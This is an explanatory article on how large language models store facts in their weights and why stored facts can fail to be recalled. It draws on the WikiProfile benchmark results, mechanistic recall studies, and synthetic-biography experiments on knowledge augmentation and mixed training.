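# Knowledge stored in language model weights that some questions cannot retrieve

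## How a language model stores and recalls a fact

A large language model learns facts from the text it trains on and stores them in its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training. Answering a question from the weights alone, without a document or search tool, is called recall. Recall can fail even when the weights hold the fact. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?" The Boardwalk was a music club in Manchester, and the answer is Oasis.

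One can ask for the same fact in several forms:

| Form | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence to complete | "Oasis played their first gig at the ..." | Boardwalk |
| Direct question | "Where did Oasis play their first show?" | The Boardwalk |
| Reverse question | "Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?" | Oasis |
| Multiple choice | The reverse question, with four options: Oasis, the Stone Roses, Happy Mondays, the Smiths | Oasis |
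| Two-hop question | "On which street was the club where Oasis played their first gig?" | Little Peter Street |

"Direct" and "reverse" refer to the order of the training text. If the text mentions Oasis and then the Boardwalk, a question is direct when it names Oasis and the answer is the club, and reverse when it names the club and the answer is Oasis. If the text mentions the club first, the labels swap. Answering the two-hop question requires both the fact about the gig and the club's address. The Boardwalk is the bridge entity, the item that links the two facts but isn't named in the question.

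A model that succeeds on one of these forms may fail on another. Calderon and colleagues describe a model that can complete the Wikipedia sentence about Oasis's first gig when given the preceding text, but can't answer a direct question about where the band first played. Another model might correctly answer where Oasis played but not who played there. These cases are illustrations, but the benchmark behind them tests for such gaps with ten questions about each fact.

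### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). The model uses the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Training repeats this prediction over an enormous body of text, adjusting the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Nobody enters facts into the model as records. Training on the sentence "Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk" directly raises the probability of "Boardwalk" after the words before it, and anything else the model gains from the sentence is a by-product.

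To write an answer longer than one token, the model adds its chosen token to the text and runs again. Each run can use only the weights and the text so far.

Inside the network, every token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers (28 to 48 of them in the models below). The vector for one token at one layer is a hidden state. A layer changes it by addition:

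new hidden state = old hidden state + attention update + MLP update

Attention moves information between positions in the text. Each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. The MLP, short for multilayer perceptron, works on each position separately. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as a matrix that expands the vector, a nonlinear function that acts as a filter, and a second matrix that shrinks the result to its original size and can add associated facts. The MLP is a little like a lookup table, with a pattern going in and related content coming out. After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

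Researchers studying recall often use probes and patching to examine hidden states. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from hidden states. If it succeeds, the information is present, but the model may not use it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge caution about drawing conclusions from presence alone. Patching tests whether the model uses the information. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) define it as overwriting some of the network's internal values during a run with values saved from a run on a different input, and observing how the output changes. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, a model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome", but answers "Paris" when they copy in the layer-20 hidden state for "Tower" from a sentence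 about the Eiffel Tower.

### One recall, step by step

The best-known account of how these parts produce a fact comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. One of their prompts is "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should continue with "Apple". Beats Music is the subject, ownership is the relation and Apple is the attribute. They studied two small, older models, GPT-2 (1.5 billion weights, 48 layers) and GPT-J (6 billion weights, 28 layers), on about 1,200 prompts each. They kept only prompts that the model completed correctly.

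The process starts at the last token of the subject, the first position where the whole name is available to the network. Over the early and middle layers, the hidden state there accumulates associations with the subject. Geva and colleagues measured this by taking the 50 vocabulary tokens that best matched the hidden state at each layer and counting how many occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share rose through the layers to nearly half. For Iron Man, GPT-2's list at layer 40 included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". Most of these associations come from the MLPs. Switching off ten consecutive early MLP sublayers in GPT-2 cut the share by about 88 percent, while switching off ten consecutive early attention sublayers cut it by less than 30 percent. In the Beats Music prompt, the words "is owned by" do not affect this process, because they come after the subject and the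 hidden state at each position depends only on that token and earlier ones.

Information from the words outside the subject has to reach the last position, where the model makes its prediction. When Geva and colleagues stopped the last position from attending to those words, the probability of the right answer fell by 35 to 45 percent at the most sensitive layers. Information about the subject arrives at later layers, so by then the last position already carries some information about what the prompt is asking for.

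In the middle and upper layers, attention then extracts the attribute from the subject's hidden state. Blocking attention from the last position to the subject at this depth lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60 percent. Part of that drop is an artifact, because blocking the first token of any prompt harms these models' predictions. When that token was left unblocked, the drop was up to 40 percent. Attention often carries the answer itself to the last position. For 68 percent of the prompts in GPT-2 and 77 percent in GPT-J, at least one attention update there had the model's final answer as its top token. Attention does more than copy the answer, which ranked on average about 1,000th among some 50,000 tokens in the subject's hidden state before attention raised it to the top. Some attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention sublayer, also store pairs of subject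 and attribute in their own weights, so the MLPs are not the only place where facts are stored. Geva and colleagues found such a head in 30 percent of these extractions in GPT-2 and 39 percent in GPT-J.

On this account, the network starts from a name in the prompt and looks up what it associates with that name. The name has to be in the prompt, but it need not come first. When it appeared later in the sentence, information from it still reached the last position at the same range of layers. The model can answer "Where did Oasis play their first show?" if the weights add something about the Boardwalk to the hidden state for "Oasis". The reverse question contains "Boardwalk" instead, so the weights have to add Oasis to the hidden state for the club, which is a different association. Nothing in the mechanism guarantees that training on one association builds the other, and in experiments on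 reversed facts, it often does not. A two-hop question needs a further lookup, from a name that the prompt does not contain. This reasoning extends the account beyond its evidence, because Geva and colleagues studied only successful recall, which does not by itself show where recall fails.

Newer models fit the outline, with complications. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 2,000 prompts each. They copied the subject's hidden state at one layer into all the layers above it, which prevents further processing at the subject's position, and looked for the earliest layer at which the model still answered correctly. On average this was around layer 5 of 32 in Llama and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen, so the processing needed at the subject's position happens early.

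However, the fact is spread over more than one layer. Hochman and colleagues searched for the layers that the subject's hidden state could not do without, and usually found several, often with gaps between them. For more than 80 percent of the facts, they also found an alternative set of deeper layers that could do the same job. These alternatives appear when researchers interfere with the network, and it remains unclear whether a model uses them in an ordinary run.

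The roles of attention layers and MLPs also vary by model family. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) compares several families and shows that in Qwen-based models, early attention layers contribute more than the MLPs at the subject's last token. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) identifies "relation heads", attention heads that respond to the relation words and promote many attributes of the matching type, largely regardless of the subject. Preliminary results suggest that this independence from the subject is weaker in larger models. Relation heads explain why a model's top candidates include wrong attributes of the right type. They may also be one reason why failed recall so often produces a plausible answer. For example, a model that cannot recall Oasis from a mention of the Boardwalk can still name a band because the question asks "which famous band".

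### What "the model knows it" can mean

In the weakest sense, a model has stored a fact if it can repeat the training text that states it. For example, given the Wikipedia passage on Oasis up to the words "first gig at the", the model produces "Boardwalk". Calderon and colleagues use roughly this sense when they call a fact "encoded" if the model can reproduce it in at least one setting. The setting that works is usually close to the training text.

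A more common test is whether the model can answer one question. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) points out that much of the research literature uses this test. By this standard, a model knows the capital of Germany if it correctly fills the blank in "The capital of Germany is \_\_". But the same model may write Berlin there and Hamburg after "The city which is the capital of Germany is called". A single wording therefore gives only a lower bound on what a model knows, as *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (Jiang, 2019) argues. For example, a model may fail to complete "Obama is a \_ by profession" correctly but succeed with "Obama worked as a \_". In the paper's experiment, searching for better wordings and combining their answers raised accuracy on LAMA, a benchmark of fill-in-the-blank facts, from 31.1 to 39.6 percent. Only the prompts changed, so the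 model's weights already supported the extra correct answers.

Multiple choice also tests a single question, and it is easier because the model only has to recognize the right answer among those given. A blind guess among four bands is right a quarter of the time.

The strictest of the three senses, for which Calderon and colleagues reserve the word "know", requires correct answers across different phrasings and in both directions. *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models* (2024) considers only wording, and separates facts that a model gets right under every wording, under only some, and under none. An even stricter test could include related facts. Fierro and colleagues ask whether a model really knows that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami if it does not know that he lives in Miami. They also surveyed 100 philosophers and computer scientists, and the two groups preferred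 different definitions of knowledge. Much disagreement about what models know probably arises because each side applies a different test to the same behavior.

Suppose a model wrongly answers the Boardwalk question with "the Stone Roses". Training may never have stored the fact in its weights, or the fact may be there but this question failed to retrieve it. *Empty shelves or lost keys?* (Calderon and Yona, 2026), a summary of the research for general readers, calls the first case an empty shelf and the second a lost key. Both count as the same error in an accuracy score, but the remedies differ. A missing fact calls for more data or a larger model, while an inaccessible one may need only a change in later training or in how the model arrives at its answer.

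A wrong answer alone does not show whether the model failed to recall the fact or never stored it. If the model reliably completes the original passage containing the fact, the wrong answer was a recall failure. If it cannot complete the passage either, the fact is more likely to be absent, though some untried prompt might still have worked. A model can also answer correctly without having stored the fact. For example, a model that never stored where Oasis first played could recall that the band formed in Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club known for new acts, and guess correctly. Calderon and colleagues therefore test for storage with thinking switched off, so that the model cannot write out such reasoning before it answers.

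## Measuring how many stored facts a model cannot recall

The Oasis example comes from work on WikiProfile, a benchmark that Calderon and colleagues at Google Research built to count how often each kind of failure occurs. It contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten questions about each. Developers almost always train on Wikipedia, so a model's training data probably included these facts, and the researchers can give the model the kind of text it learned them from.

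### From a paragraph to ten questions

Google's model Gemini-2.5-Pro did most of the construction. It picked out names, dates, numbers and other possible answers from the opening paragraphs of 10,000 Wikipedia pages. Each answer had to be the only correct way to continue the text before it, stay true over time, and be hard to guess. Under the instructions, "South Africa" is unacceptable as the end of "Airlink is based in Johannesburg, ..." because supplying it takes no knowledge of Airlink. An example of an acceptable answer is Vincent Price, as the horror actor heard in Michael Jackson's "Thriller".

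The model then wrote questions about 5,000 candidate facts and checked them against Google Search. A fact was removed if any question about it allowed several answers. The researchers inspected by hand the 237 facts for which four strong models all failed the same question, and removed 43.

One of the surviving facts is about the Scottish band Love and Money. According to Wikipedia, three former members of the band Friends Again formed it in Glasgow in 1985, along with the bassist Bobby Paterson. Two of the ten questions test storage. One gives the model the Wikipedia paragraph up to the words "along with bassist" and asks it to continue. The other gives the same background and asks for the bassist's name.

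Four more questions omit the paragraph. Two are direct questions, with Paterson as the answer, and two are reverse questions, with Love and Money as the answer. Each pair has one version close to Wikipedia's wording and one in conversational English. The last four questions repeat these as multiple choice and are not used to decide whether a model knows the fact.

### Scoring a fact

Calderon and colleagues put every question to 13 models, with and without thinking, and collected eight answers each time. Gemini-2.5-Pro graded the answers, about 4.5 million in all. Besides "correct" and "incorrect" it could choose "partially", for answers that are right but too general, or "other", for refusals and answers that neither match nor contradict the right one. The grade of a question q ignores those last two labels:

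g(q) = correct / (correct + incorrect)

A model passes a question if g(q) is above 0.5. The weights count as holding the fact if the model passes **at least one** of the two storage questions with thinking switched off. The model counts as knowing the fact if it passes **all four** of the direct and reverse questions.

Take an invented fact, that the architect Ilse Varn designed the Harrowby Observatory, and suppose a model gives these answers:

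| Question | Without thinking | g(q) | With thinking | g(q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the paragraph | 3 correct, 4 incorrect, 1 other | 0.43 | not tested | |
| Question after the paragraph | 7 correct, 1 incorrect | 0.88 | not tested | |
| Direct, close to the source | 8 correct | 1.00 | 8 correct | 1.00 |
| Direct, conversational | 6 correct, 2 incorrect | 0.75 | 7 correct, 1 incorrect | 0.88 |
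| Reverse, close to the source | 3 correct, 5 incorrect | 0.38 | 6 correct, 2 incorrect | 0.75 |
| Reverse, conversational | 5 correct, 3 incorrect | 0.63 | 7 correct, 1 incorrect | 0.88 |

The model fails to continue the paragraph but passes the other storage question, so the fact counts as stored. Without thinking, it fails one reverse question, and that is enough for it not to know the fact. With thinking it passes all four. The fact therefore gets the profile "recall with thinking", one of five:

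| Profile | Stored? | Known without thinking? | Known with thinking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage failure ("encoding failure" in the paper) | No | No | No |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Not considered |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inference without storage ("inference without encoding") | No | No | Yes |

If the model had answered that reverse question correctly four times out of eight with thinking, the grade would have been exactly 0.5, which is not a pass, and the profile would have been recall failure. The last profile covers facts that a model probably works out from other stored knowledge, though some may be stored facts that both storage questions failed to detect. A sixth combination, known without thinking but not stored, occurred in fewer than 0.5 percent of cases, and Calderon and colleagues set it aside as noise.

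### What the 13 models store and recall

These are the results for seven of the models, as percentages of all facts. The "stored" column is the sum of the next three columns, apart from rounding. Inference without storage makes up the remainder and never exceeds 1 percent here.

| Model | Stored | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Recall failure | Storage failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 1.6 |
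| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 6.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 23.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63.8 | 23.6 | 7.4 | 32.8 | 35.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 85.2 |

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models store 95 to 98 percent of the facts. Without thinking, Gemini-3-Pro stores but fails to recall 26 percent of all the facts, and GPT-5 stores but fails to recall 34 percent. Thinking reduces those figures to 11 and 12 percent. Recall failures account for 87 percent of the facts that Gemini-3-Pro still gets wrong with thinking, and 75 percent of those that GPT-5 does. GPT-5.2 is newer than GPT-5 but stores and recalls fewer facts.

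The study tested four models from Gemma 3, Google's family of open models, with 1 billion to 27 billion weights. From the smallest model to the largest, storage failures fall from 85 to 23 percent, while recall failures rise from 13 to about 32 percent, with most of the increase between 1B and 4B. Calderon and colleagues conclude that making a model larger helps it store more facts but does not necessarily improve its access to them.

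Larger Gemma models recall a greater share of the facts they store. Direct recall rises from 6 percent of stored facts in the 1B model to 24 and 37 percent in the two intermediate sizes and 47 percent in the 27B model. The number of unrecalled facts still rises with model size, because the larger models store so many more facts.

Popularity matters more for recall than for storage. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the least-viewed fifth, using page views as a rough stand-in for how often a fact appears in training data. Gemini-3-Pro stores 99.5 percent of the popular facts and 94.5 percent of the rare ones, a gap of 5 points. Of the facts it stores, it directly recalls 84.6 percent of the popular ones and 63.3 percent of the rare ones, a gap of 21 points. The recall gap was also larger than the storage gap in nine other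 models, though not in Gemma 3 1B, 4B and 12B. Researchers had usually attributed errors about rare facts to a lack of storage capacity. On these figures, a strong model has stored most of the rare facts in the benchmark but has trouble recalling them.

### How much of the gap comes from the scoring rules

The storage test requires a model to pass at least one of two questions, while the recall test requires it to pass all four, so the tests would produce a gap even if every question were equally hard. A model with an independent 90 percent chance of passing each question would pass the storage test 99 percent of the time (1 − 0.1²) and the recall test only 66 percent of the time (0.9⁴). These hypothetical figures are close to the real ones for GPT-5.

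The asymmetry is deliberate, because one success in a familiar context is evidence that the weights hold a fact, while a model that knows a fact dependably should recall it even when the question's wording or direction changes. These definitions are reasonable, but they make the size of the gap depend partly on how many questions the recall test includes, since adding a fifth could lower the score but not raise it.

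GPT-5's results help separate the effect of the rules from the effect of recall. Of the facts it stores, it passes both direct questions for 82.9 percent and both reverse questions for 74 percent. It passes all four for about 65 percent, close to the 61 percent expected if success in one direction were independent of success in the other. The failures in each direction therefore largely involve different facts, and requiring success in both raises the failure rate from 17 percent on direct questions alone to 35 percent.

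The 17 percent is the cleaner measure of failed recall because both storage questions also run in the direct direction. A model that answers them can get from Love and Money to Bobby Paterson, but it may never have stored the link from Bobby Paterson to Love and Money. Calderon and colleagues reply that models recognize the answers to reverse questions in multiple choice about as well as those to direct questions, so some link in the reverse direction must exist. Even if that reply is wrong, GPT-5 cannot recall about one in six of its stored facts when it has to answer directly without the paragraph.

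The popularity result should be discounted similarly. *When a Model Gets a Fact Wrong* (2026), a blog post about the study, concedes that a lenient test and a strict one will always differ, but argues that the popularity pattern survives because a scoring artifact would affect popular and rare facts alike. This doesn't follow, because a strict rule magnifies differences and a lenient one that nearly every fact passes hides them. If the two directions are independent and equally hard, Gemini-3-Pro's scores correspond to passing each direction for 92 percent of popular stored facts and 80 percent of rare ones, a gap of 12 points instead of 21. The 12-point gap is still more than twice the storage gap, so rare facts are probably harder to recall, but by less than the headline comparison suggests.

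Calderon and colleagues checked several other choices:

- They tried five other pass thresholds. Storage in the strongest models stayed close to complete even when a pass required a grade above 0.99.
- They regraded 4,160 answers with GPT-5, which agreed with Gemini-2.5-Pro on 98.2 percent. This matters because Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote the questions, graded the answers and was also one of the models under test.
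- They compared three ways of treating partial and unclear answers. GPT-5's direct recall stayed between 61.6 and 63.2 percent.
- They estimated the noise from random sampling. With eight answers per question, the share of facts passing a given question was stable to within about half a percentage point.

These checks make grading errors and bad luck unlikely explanations. They do not address the difference between "at least one" and "all four", which stays the same at every threshold.

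In the storage test, the source paragraph may help a model infer an answer it never stored. The paragraphs average 116 words, and the one about Love and Money names the city, the year, the earlier band and three of the musicians, which considerably narrows the list of possible bassists. The main safeguards are the filter for guessable answers and the rule that thinking stays off, but a language model judged which answers were guessable. Gemma 3 1B passes the test for only 14 percent of the facts, so the paragraphs don't simply give the answers away, but larger models are also better at using hints. A better control would be to test models on paragraphs about events after their training ended, where any success would have to come from inference.

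Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, found evidence that a fact that passes the test for being "stored" is not held as a single record that every question draws on. They followed OLMo-3-7B, an open model with published snapshots from its training, on 230 simple facts such as countries' capitals. They tested each fact in six formats, including sentence completion, open questions, multiple choice and judging whether a statement is true. If all formats drew on one shared record, a fact that the model can produce in one format should be available in every other format it has already mastered. In 48 percent of 1,031 testable cases, the fact was not available in the other format at the expected point in training. The figure for a 32-billion-weight version was 50 percent. These failures are not all permanent, because a fact that arrived late also counts as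 a miss.

If Elhelo and colleagues are right, some of WikiProfile's recall failures are facts that a model has learned for continuing a text but not for answering questions. Storage problems and recall problems would then be less distinct than the five profiles imply. The model would still hold the information in some form, and a test using only questions would not detect it.

The benchmark also covers a narrow range of facts. Each question needs only one fact, and the facts come from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages, which are among the most widely copied texts on the internet. The finding that strong models store 95 to 98 percent of these facts may not hold for specialist literature, local news or details deep inside long articles, where storage failures may be much more common.

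### Later measurements

The strongest models in the study are no longer the newest. By December 2026, Google had released Gemini 4 and OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic's current model was Claude Fable 5.2. The study includes no Claude models. When Calderon and colleagues presented the work to a wider audience in August 2026, they reported on the same 13 models.

In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) used a much smaller hint than a paragraph. They gave the model only the first token of the correct answer and let it continue. They tested 16 open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with between 270 million and 72 billion weights, on three sets of English trivia and search questions. Their main results exclude one-token answers, since the hint would be the whole answer.

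Supplying the correct first token of the answer fixed between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. The improvement depends on which token the model receives. A random first token lowered accuracy in every model. In checks on Llama 3.1, a plausible but wrong token also lowered accuracy, while a generic opening phrase made no difference. The improvement also depends on how highly the model had already ranked the correct token. The hint fixed about two-thirds of the errors when that token had been the model's second to fifth choice, but less than a third when it had ranked below the top thousand.

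A correct first token may simply help a model guess, so Sok and colleagues do not treat an error corrected by this hint as proof that the model had stored the fact. As a further check, they let the models reason in writing without the hint and sampled several attempts. The models could also correct most of the errors that the hint had corrected this way. Failed recall is therefore the likelier explanation for most of them, although written reasoning can also produce an answer by inference.

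Both studies found that a hint can fix a large share of the errors that bigger models still make, but they differ on whether that share keeps growing with model size. In one study, the hint corrected between 40 and 50 percent of errors in 13 of the 16 models, including those with 70 and 72 billion weights, and a smaller share only in the three weakest. In WikiProfile, the share of Gemma 3's errors without thinking that concern stored facts keeps rising, from 36 percent at 4B to 63 percent at 27B. The studies used different questions and very different hints, so neither percentage is a fixed property of a model.

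A pass mark of 0.5 also hides degrees of failure, because a model that answers correctly once in eight attempts gets the same result as one that never does. According to *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), a model that fails to recall a fact can often still produce the correct answer, but with low probability. Reinforcement learning that rewards those rare correct answers can make the model give them reliably without teaching it new facts. This works only if the model produces the correct answer at least occasionally.

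Recalling several facts at once is harder still. *ListQA* (Vaideeswaran, 2026) tested 34 models on 9,045 questions with lists of three to ten items as answers, such as the college teams that went undefeated between 2000 and 2024. The score penalizes both missing and wrong items. Without thinking, the best model scored below 37 percent. Giving the models the relevant Wikipedia page raised scores greatly, and Vaideeswaran takes this as confirmation that models can organize facts but struggle to retrieve them from their weights. But the page contains the answers, so it would raise scores even if the models had never stored them. WikiProfile tests storage with questions that stop before the answer appears. ListQA has no equivalent, so its low scores could reflect missing facts, failed recall or both.

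## Pretraining data that make a memorized fact extractable

If a model trained on the web correctly says where Abraham Lincoln was born, it may have learned the answer from a biography or from the same question in its training data. The training data are usually too large to rule out the second possibility. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by inventing the facts and training small models from scratch. They studied extraction, which means answering a question about a fact that appeared in the training data only as running text. They varied the text used in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, and measured which versions allowed extraction.

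### One biography per person

Each of the 100,000 invented people has a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer, and the city where the employer has its headquarters. A program draws the first five independently and at random, so a person's university does not help predict the employer. It then writes a biography with one sentence per attribute, choosing each sentence from about 50 templates.

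In the basic version, every person has one biography, the attributes always come in the same order, and the name appears only in the first sentence. One biography starts with "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996," then mentions her early years in Princeton, her studies at MIT and her major in communications, and then says "She had a professional role at Meta Platforms."

The experiment has three steps:

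1. A GPT-2 model with 124 million weights trains on the biographies alone, reading each one about 540 times.
2. The model then trains on six questions and answers about each person in one half of the population, such as "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?" This is fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that adapts an existing model to a task.
3. The model answers the same questions about the other half. It has read their biographies but has never seen a question about them. Only exact answers count.

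After the first step, the model predicts the first token of each attribute in the biographies with over 99 percent accuracy. Fine-tuning can also bring it close to perfect accuracy on the training questions. But it correctly answers only 9.7 percent of the questions about the other half of the people.

Birth dates account for more than half of that small score. The model gets 33 percent of them right and does poorly on the other attributes. The birth date is the only attribute that always comes directly after the name. Some of the other correct answers are probably guesses, since answering "New York" every time would be right for about 14 percent of employers' cities.

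A model with 682 million weights had the same problem after training on each biography 1,350 times. Allen-Zhu and Li also fine-tuned with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Accuracy improved only slightly, so the problem was not simply that fine-tuning had overwritten the facts.

### Five biographies per person

Allen-Zhu and Li then changed the biographies to state the same facts in several wordings or orders. They call this knowledge augmentation.

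| Biographies of each person | Correct answers about the other half (%) |
|---|---|
| One, in the standard order | 9.7 |
| One, in a random order | 4.4 |
| Five wordings, all in the standard order | 41 |
| Five random orders of the same sentences | 70 |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6 |

The amount of training stayed the same, so a model with five biographies per person was trained on each one about a fifth as often. The improvement therefore comes from variety, not from more exposure to the facts. One biography per person in a random order gave worse results than one in the standard order, probably because the birth date no longer reliably follows the name. Varying the order helped here only when the same person's biographies used several orders.

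The pattern also held for a Llama architecture and for more natural biographies that a Llama model wrote. In later work, Allen-Zhu and Li found similar results with up to 20 million people and a model with a billion weights.

### Why the name does not lead to the employer

Training rewards a model for predicting "Meta Platforms" from any information in the preceding text. In a single fixed biography, Anya's birth date, birth city, university and major together identify her about as well as her name does. A model that associates Meta with this combination can complete the biography perfectly. But the question about her employer contains only her name, so the model cannot use that association.

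Allen-Zhu and Li tested this explanation with a position probe. They ran the biographies through the pretrained model and trained a linear classifier to predict the attributes from the last layer's hidden states. They froze the network, apart from a small adjustment to how it represents input tokens. They probed six positions, one just before each attribute, and tested whether all six attributes could be predicted from each position.

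With one biography per person, the probe identified the employer with 99.5 percent accuracy just before the text stated it. One attribute earlier, accuracy was about 2 percent, close to the 1.5 percent expected from guessing. With five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, accuracy was 99.9 percent at the first position, after the name but before any attributes.

The birth date was readable at the first position even with one biography, yet the model answered only a third of the questions about it. Words such as "was born on" precede that position, and the model may need them as well as the name to produce the date. A second probe therefore used the name alone. Its accuracy closely followed question accuracy across the versions of the data, so the versions that made an attribute readable at the name also made it extractable.

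When attributes are only partly shuffled, retrieving one can still partly depend on another appearing first. In another version, the birth date always came before the birth city, the university before the major, and the employer before its city, while the order of these pairs varied. The probe predicted the second attribute in a pair much more accurately once the first had appeared. More biographies per person weakened this effect but did not remove it.

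Training a model on text in both directions does not solve the problem. BERT, an older kind of language model, learns to fill in hidden words using the text on either side. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a version of GPT-2 this way, and it could answer questions about birth dates and majors but did poorly on the other attributes. The model fills in a hidden word from the visible words most closely related to it, so it can get "WA" from "Bellevue" without connecting either to the person. The parts of a birth date do not predict each other, and many majors are single words, so the model has to use the name for these.

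### Adding questions to pretraining

Even with one biography per person, a model can learn to extract the facts if it sees questions early enough in training. In mixed training, the model trains simultaneously on everyone's biographies and on questions about half of the people. It then correctly answers 86.6 percent of the questions about the other half, or 77.7 percent when Llama wrote the biographies.

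The model first learns to answer the questions in its training data. Its accuracy then rises on the biographies of the people in those questions, and later catches up on other people's biographies. After that, it begins to answer questions about those other people. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to students who "study to pass the test", starting from past exam questions and using the textbook to find the answers. A question contains the person's name and no other attribute, so the model has to link the name directly to the answer. It then seems to apply the same kind of link to the biographies.

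Questions and answers made up 80 percent of the training text, far more than in ordinary pretraining, and accuracy fell when Allen-Zhu and Li reduced that share. Only 2 percent of the text used to train the original Llama came from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site.

Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, repeated mixed training with 10,000 invented people and four GPT-2 models of 20 to 210 million weights. They were mainly studying how to remove facts from models, but first had to make the facts extractable. The models scored about 80 percent, with credit for partly correct answers, on questions about people whose questions were not in the training data. The models learned to answer questions sooner about people whose biographies appeared ten times as often, but the final scores were similar.

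Training on a mix of biographies and questions can make facts extractable, but the model may still store them inefficiently. In *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, Howe and Wingate (2026) compared ordinary mixed training with a version that used a separate set of tokens for each format, which makes it hard for the model to share anything between the two. The small models they tested did worse with ordinary mixed training. Howe and Wingate interpret this as the formats competing for space in the weights.

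### Spillover from well-documented people

The web has thousands of pages about some people and one about others. To imitate this, Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" to the pretraining data, with five reworded and shuffled biographies each. The original people still had one biography each, in a random order. They fine-tuned the model only on questions about the celebrities.

Accuracy on the original people rose from 4.4 to 86.8 percent, although their own biographies had not changed. With the biographies written by Llama, it rose from 10.0 to 76.3 percent. The probes could now detect these people's attributes earlier in the text, often at the name. The model apparently learned from the varied biographies a general way of storing facts about people, which it then used for everyone.

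The spillover depends on how similar the two groups' texts are. Replacing the celebrities' biographies with ordinary text from Wikipedia and books improved the model's English but did little to make facts extractable. The benefit was also smaller when the two groups' biographies differed in format, for example when only one group had a fixed sentence order.

In WikiProfile, even Gemini-3-Pro has more trouble recalling rare facts than popular ones. The gap would be small if spillover worked as well in commercial models as it does in the biography tests. Some spillover may still occur, since Gemini-3-Pro recalls most of the rare facts it stores, but WikiProfile and the biography tests are too different for a direct comparison.

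The choice of fine-tuning questions may matter too. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2024) reports that fine-tuning on little-known facts makes a model's answers less accurate than fine-tuning on well-known ones, even when pretraining included all of them. Fine-tuning on poorly stored facts can teach the model to ignore the name in the question and give a generic, plausible answer. Allen-Zhu and Li saw almost no difference when they fine-tuned on the less-documented people instead of the celebrities, probably because the spillover had already made those people's facts accessible and few were still poorly stored.

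### How recall develops during training

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, followed the process over time. They used similar invented people but generated a new biography every time a person came up, with new wordings and a new order. The test used wordings that the model had not seen for that person. The main model had 44 million weights, and it learned in three phases:

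1. It quickly learns which values are common for each attribute, such as which cities people come from.
2. Its performance then stops improving, at the level of an ideal model that knows these overall frequencies but nothing about individuals.
3. It starts to learn which attributes belong to which person.

The length of the plateau in the second phase grows almost in proportion to the number of people in the training data. During the plateau, the model develops the attention patterns that recall requires. Zucchet and colleagues showed this by training a new model from scratch while supplying it with attention patterns from a model saved later in training. When those patterns came from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau.

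They attribute the delay to how training corrects errors. Until attention connects the attribute's position to the name, the correction for a wrong prediction is spread over many irrelevant tokens. Once the connection exists, the correction reaches the name, where the MLPs can store the association between the name and the attribute.

This may partly explain the spillover. Frequent people appear often enough in training for the model to develop the right attention patterns, which it can then use for everyone else. Zucchet and colleagues varied how often people appeared by making the probability of the person ranked *i* proportional to *i*<sup>−α</sup>. With α = 0, everyone appears equally often. The plateau was shortest with α between 0.6 and 0.8, but a more uneven distribution led to overfitting. The model also takes longer to learn about rare people after the plateau. Training on a small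 group first and then on everyone worked better than any fixed distribution they tried.

In the same setup, shuffling the attributes was crucial, and the model also needed some variety in wording. But variety can slow learning. In *Facts in Stats*, Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) trained tiny four-layer models on 100 pairs of arbitrary tokens placed in ten kinds of surrounding sequence. They varied how many kinds each pair appeared in during training and tested the pairs in the others. In some versions of the experiment, a model that had seen a pair in very few kinds never learned to recall it in a new one, however long it trained. More variety worked better in the end, but a medium amount was best when training was short.

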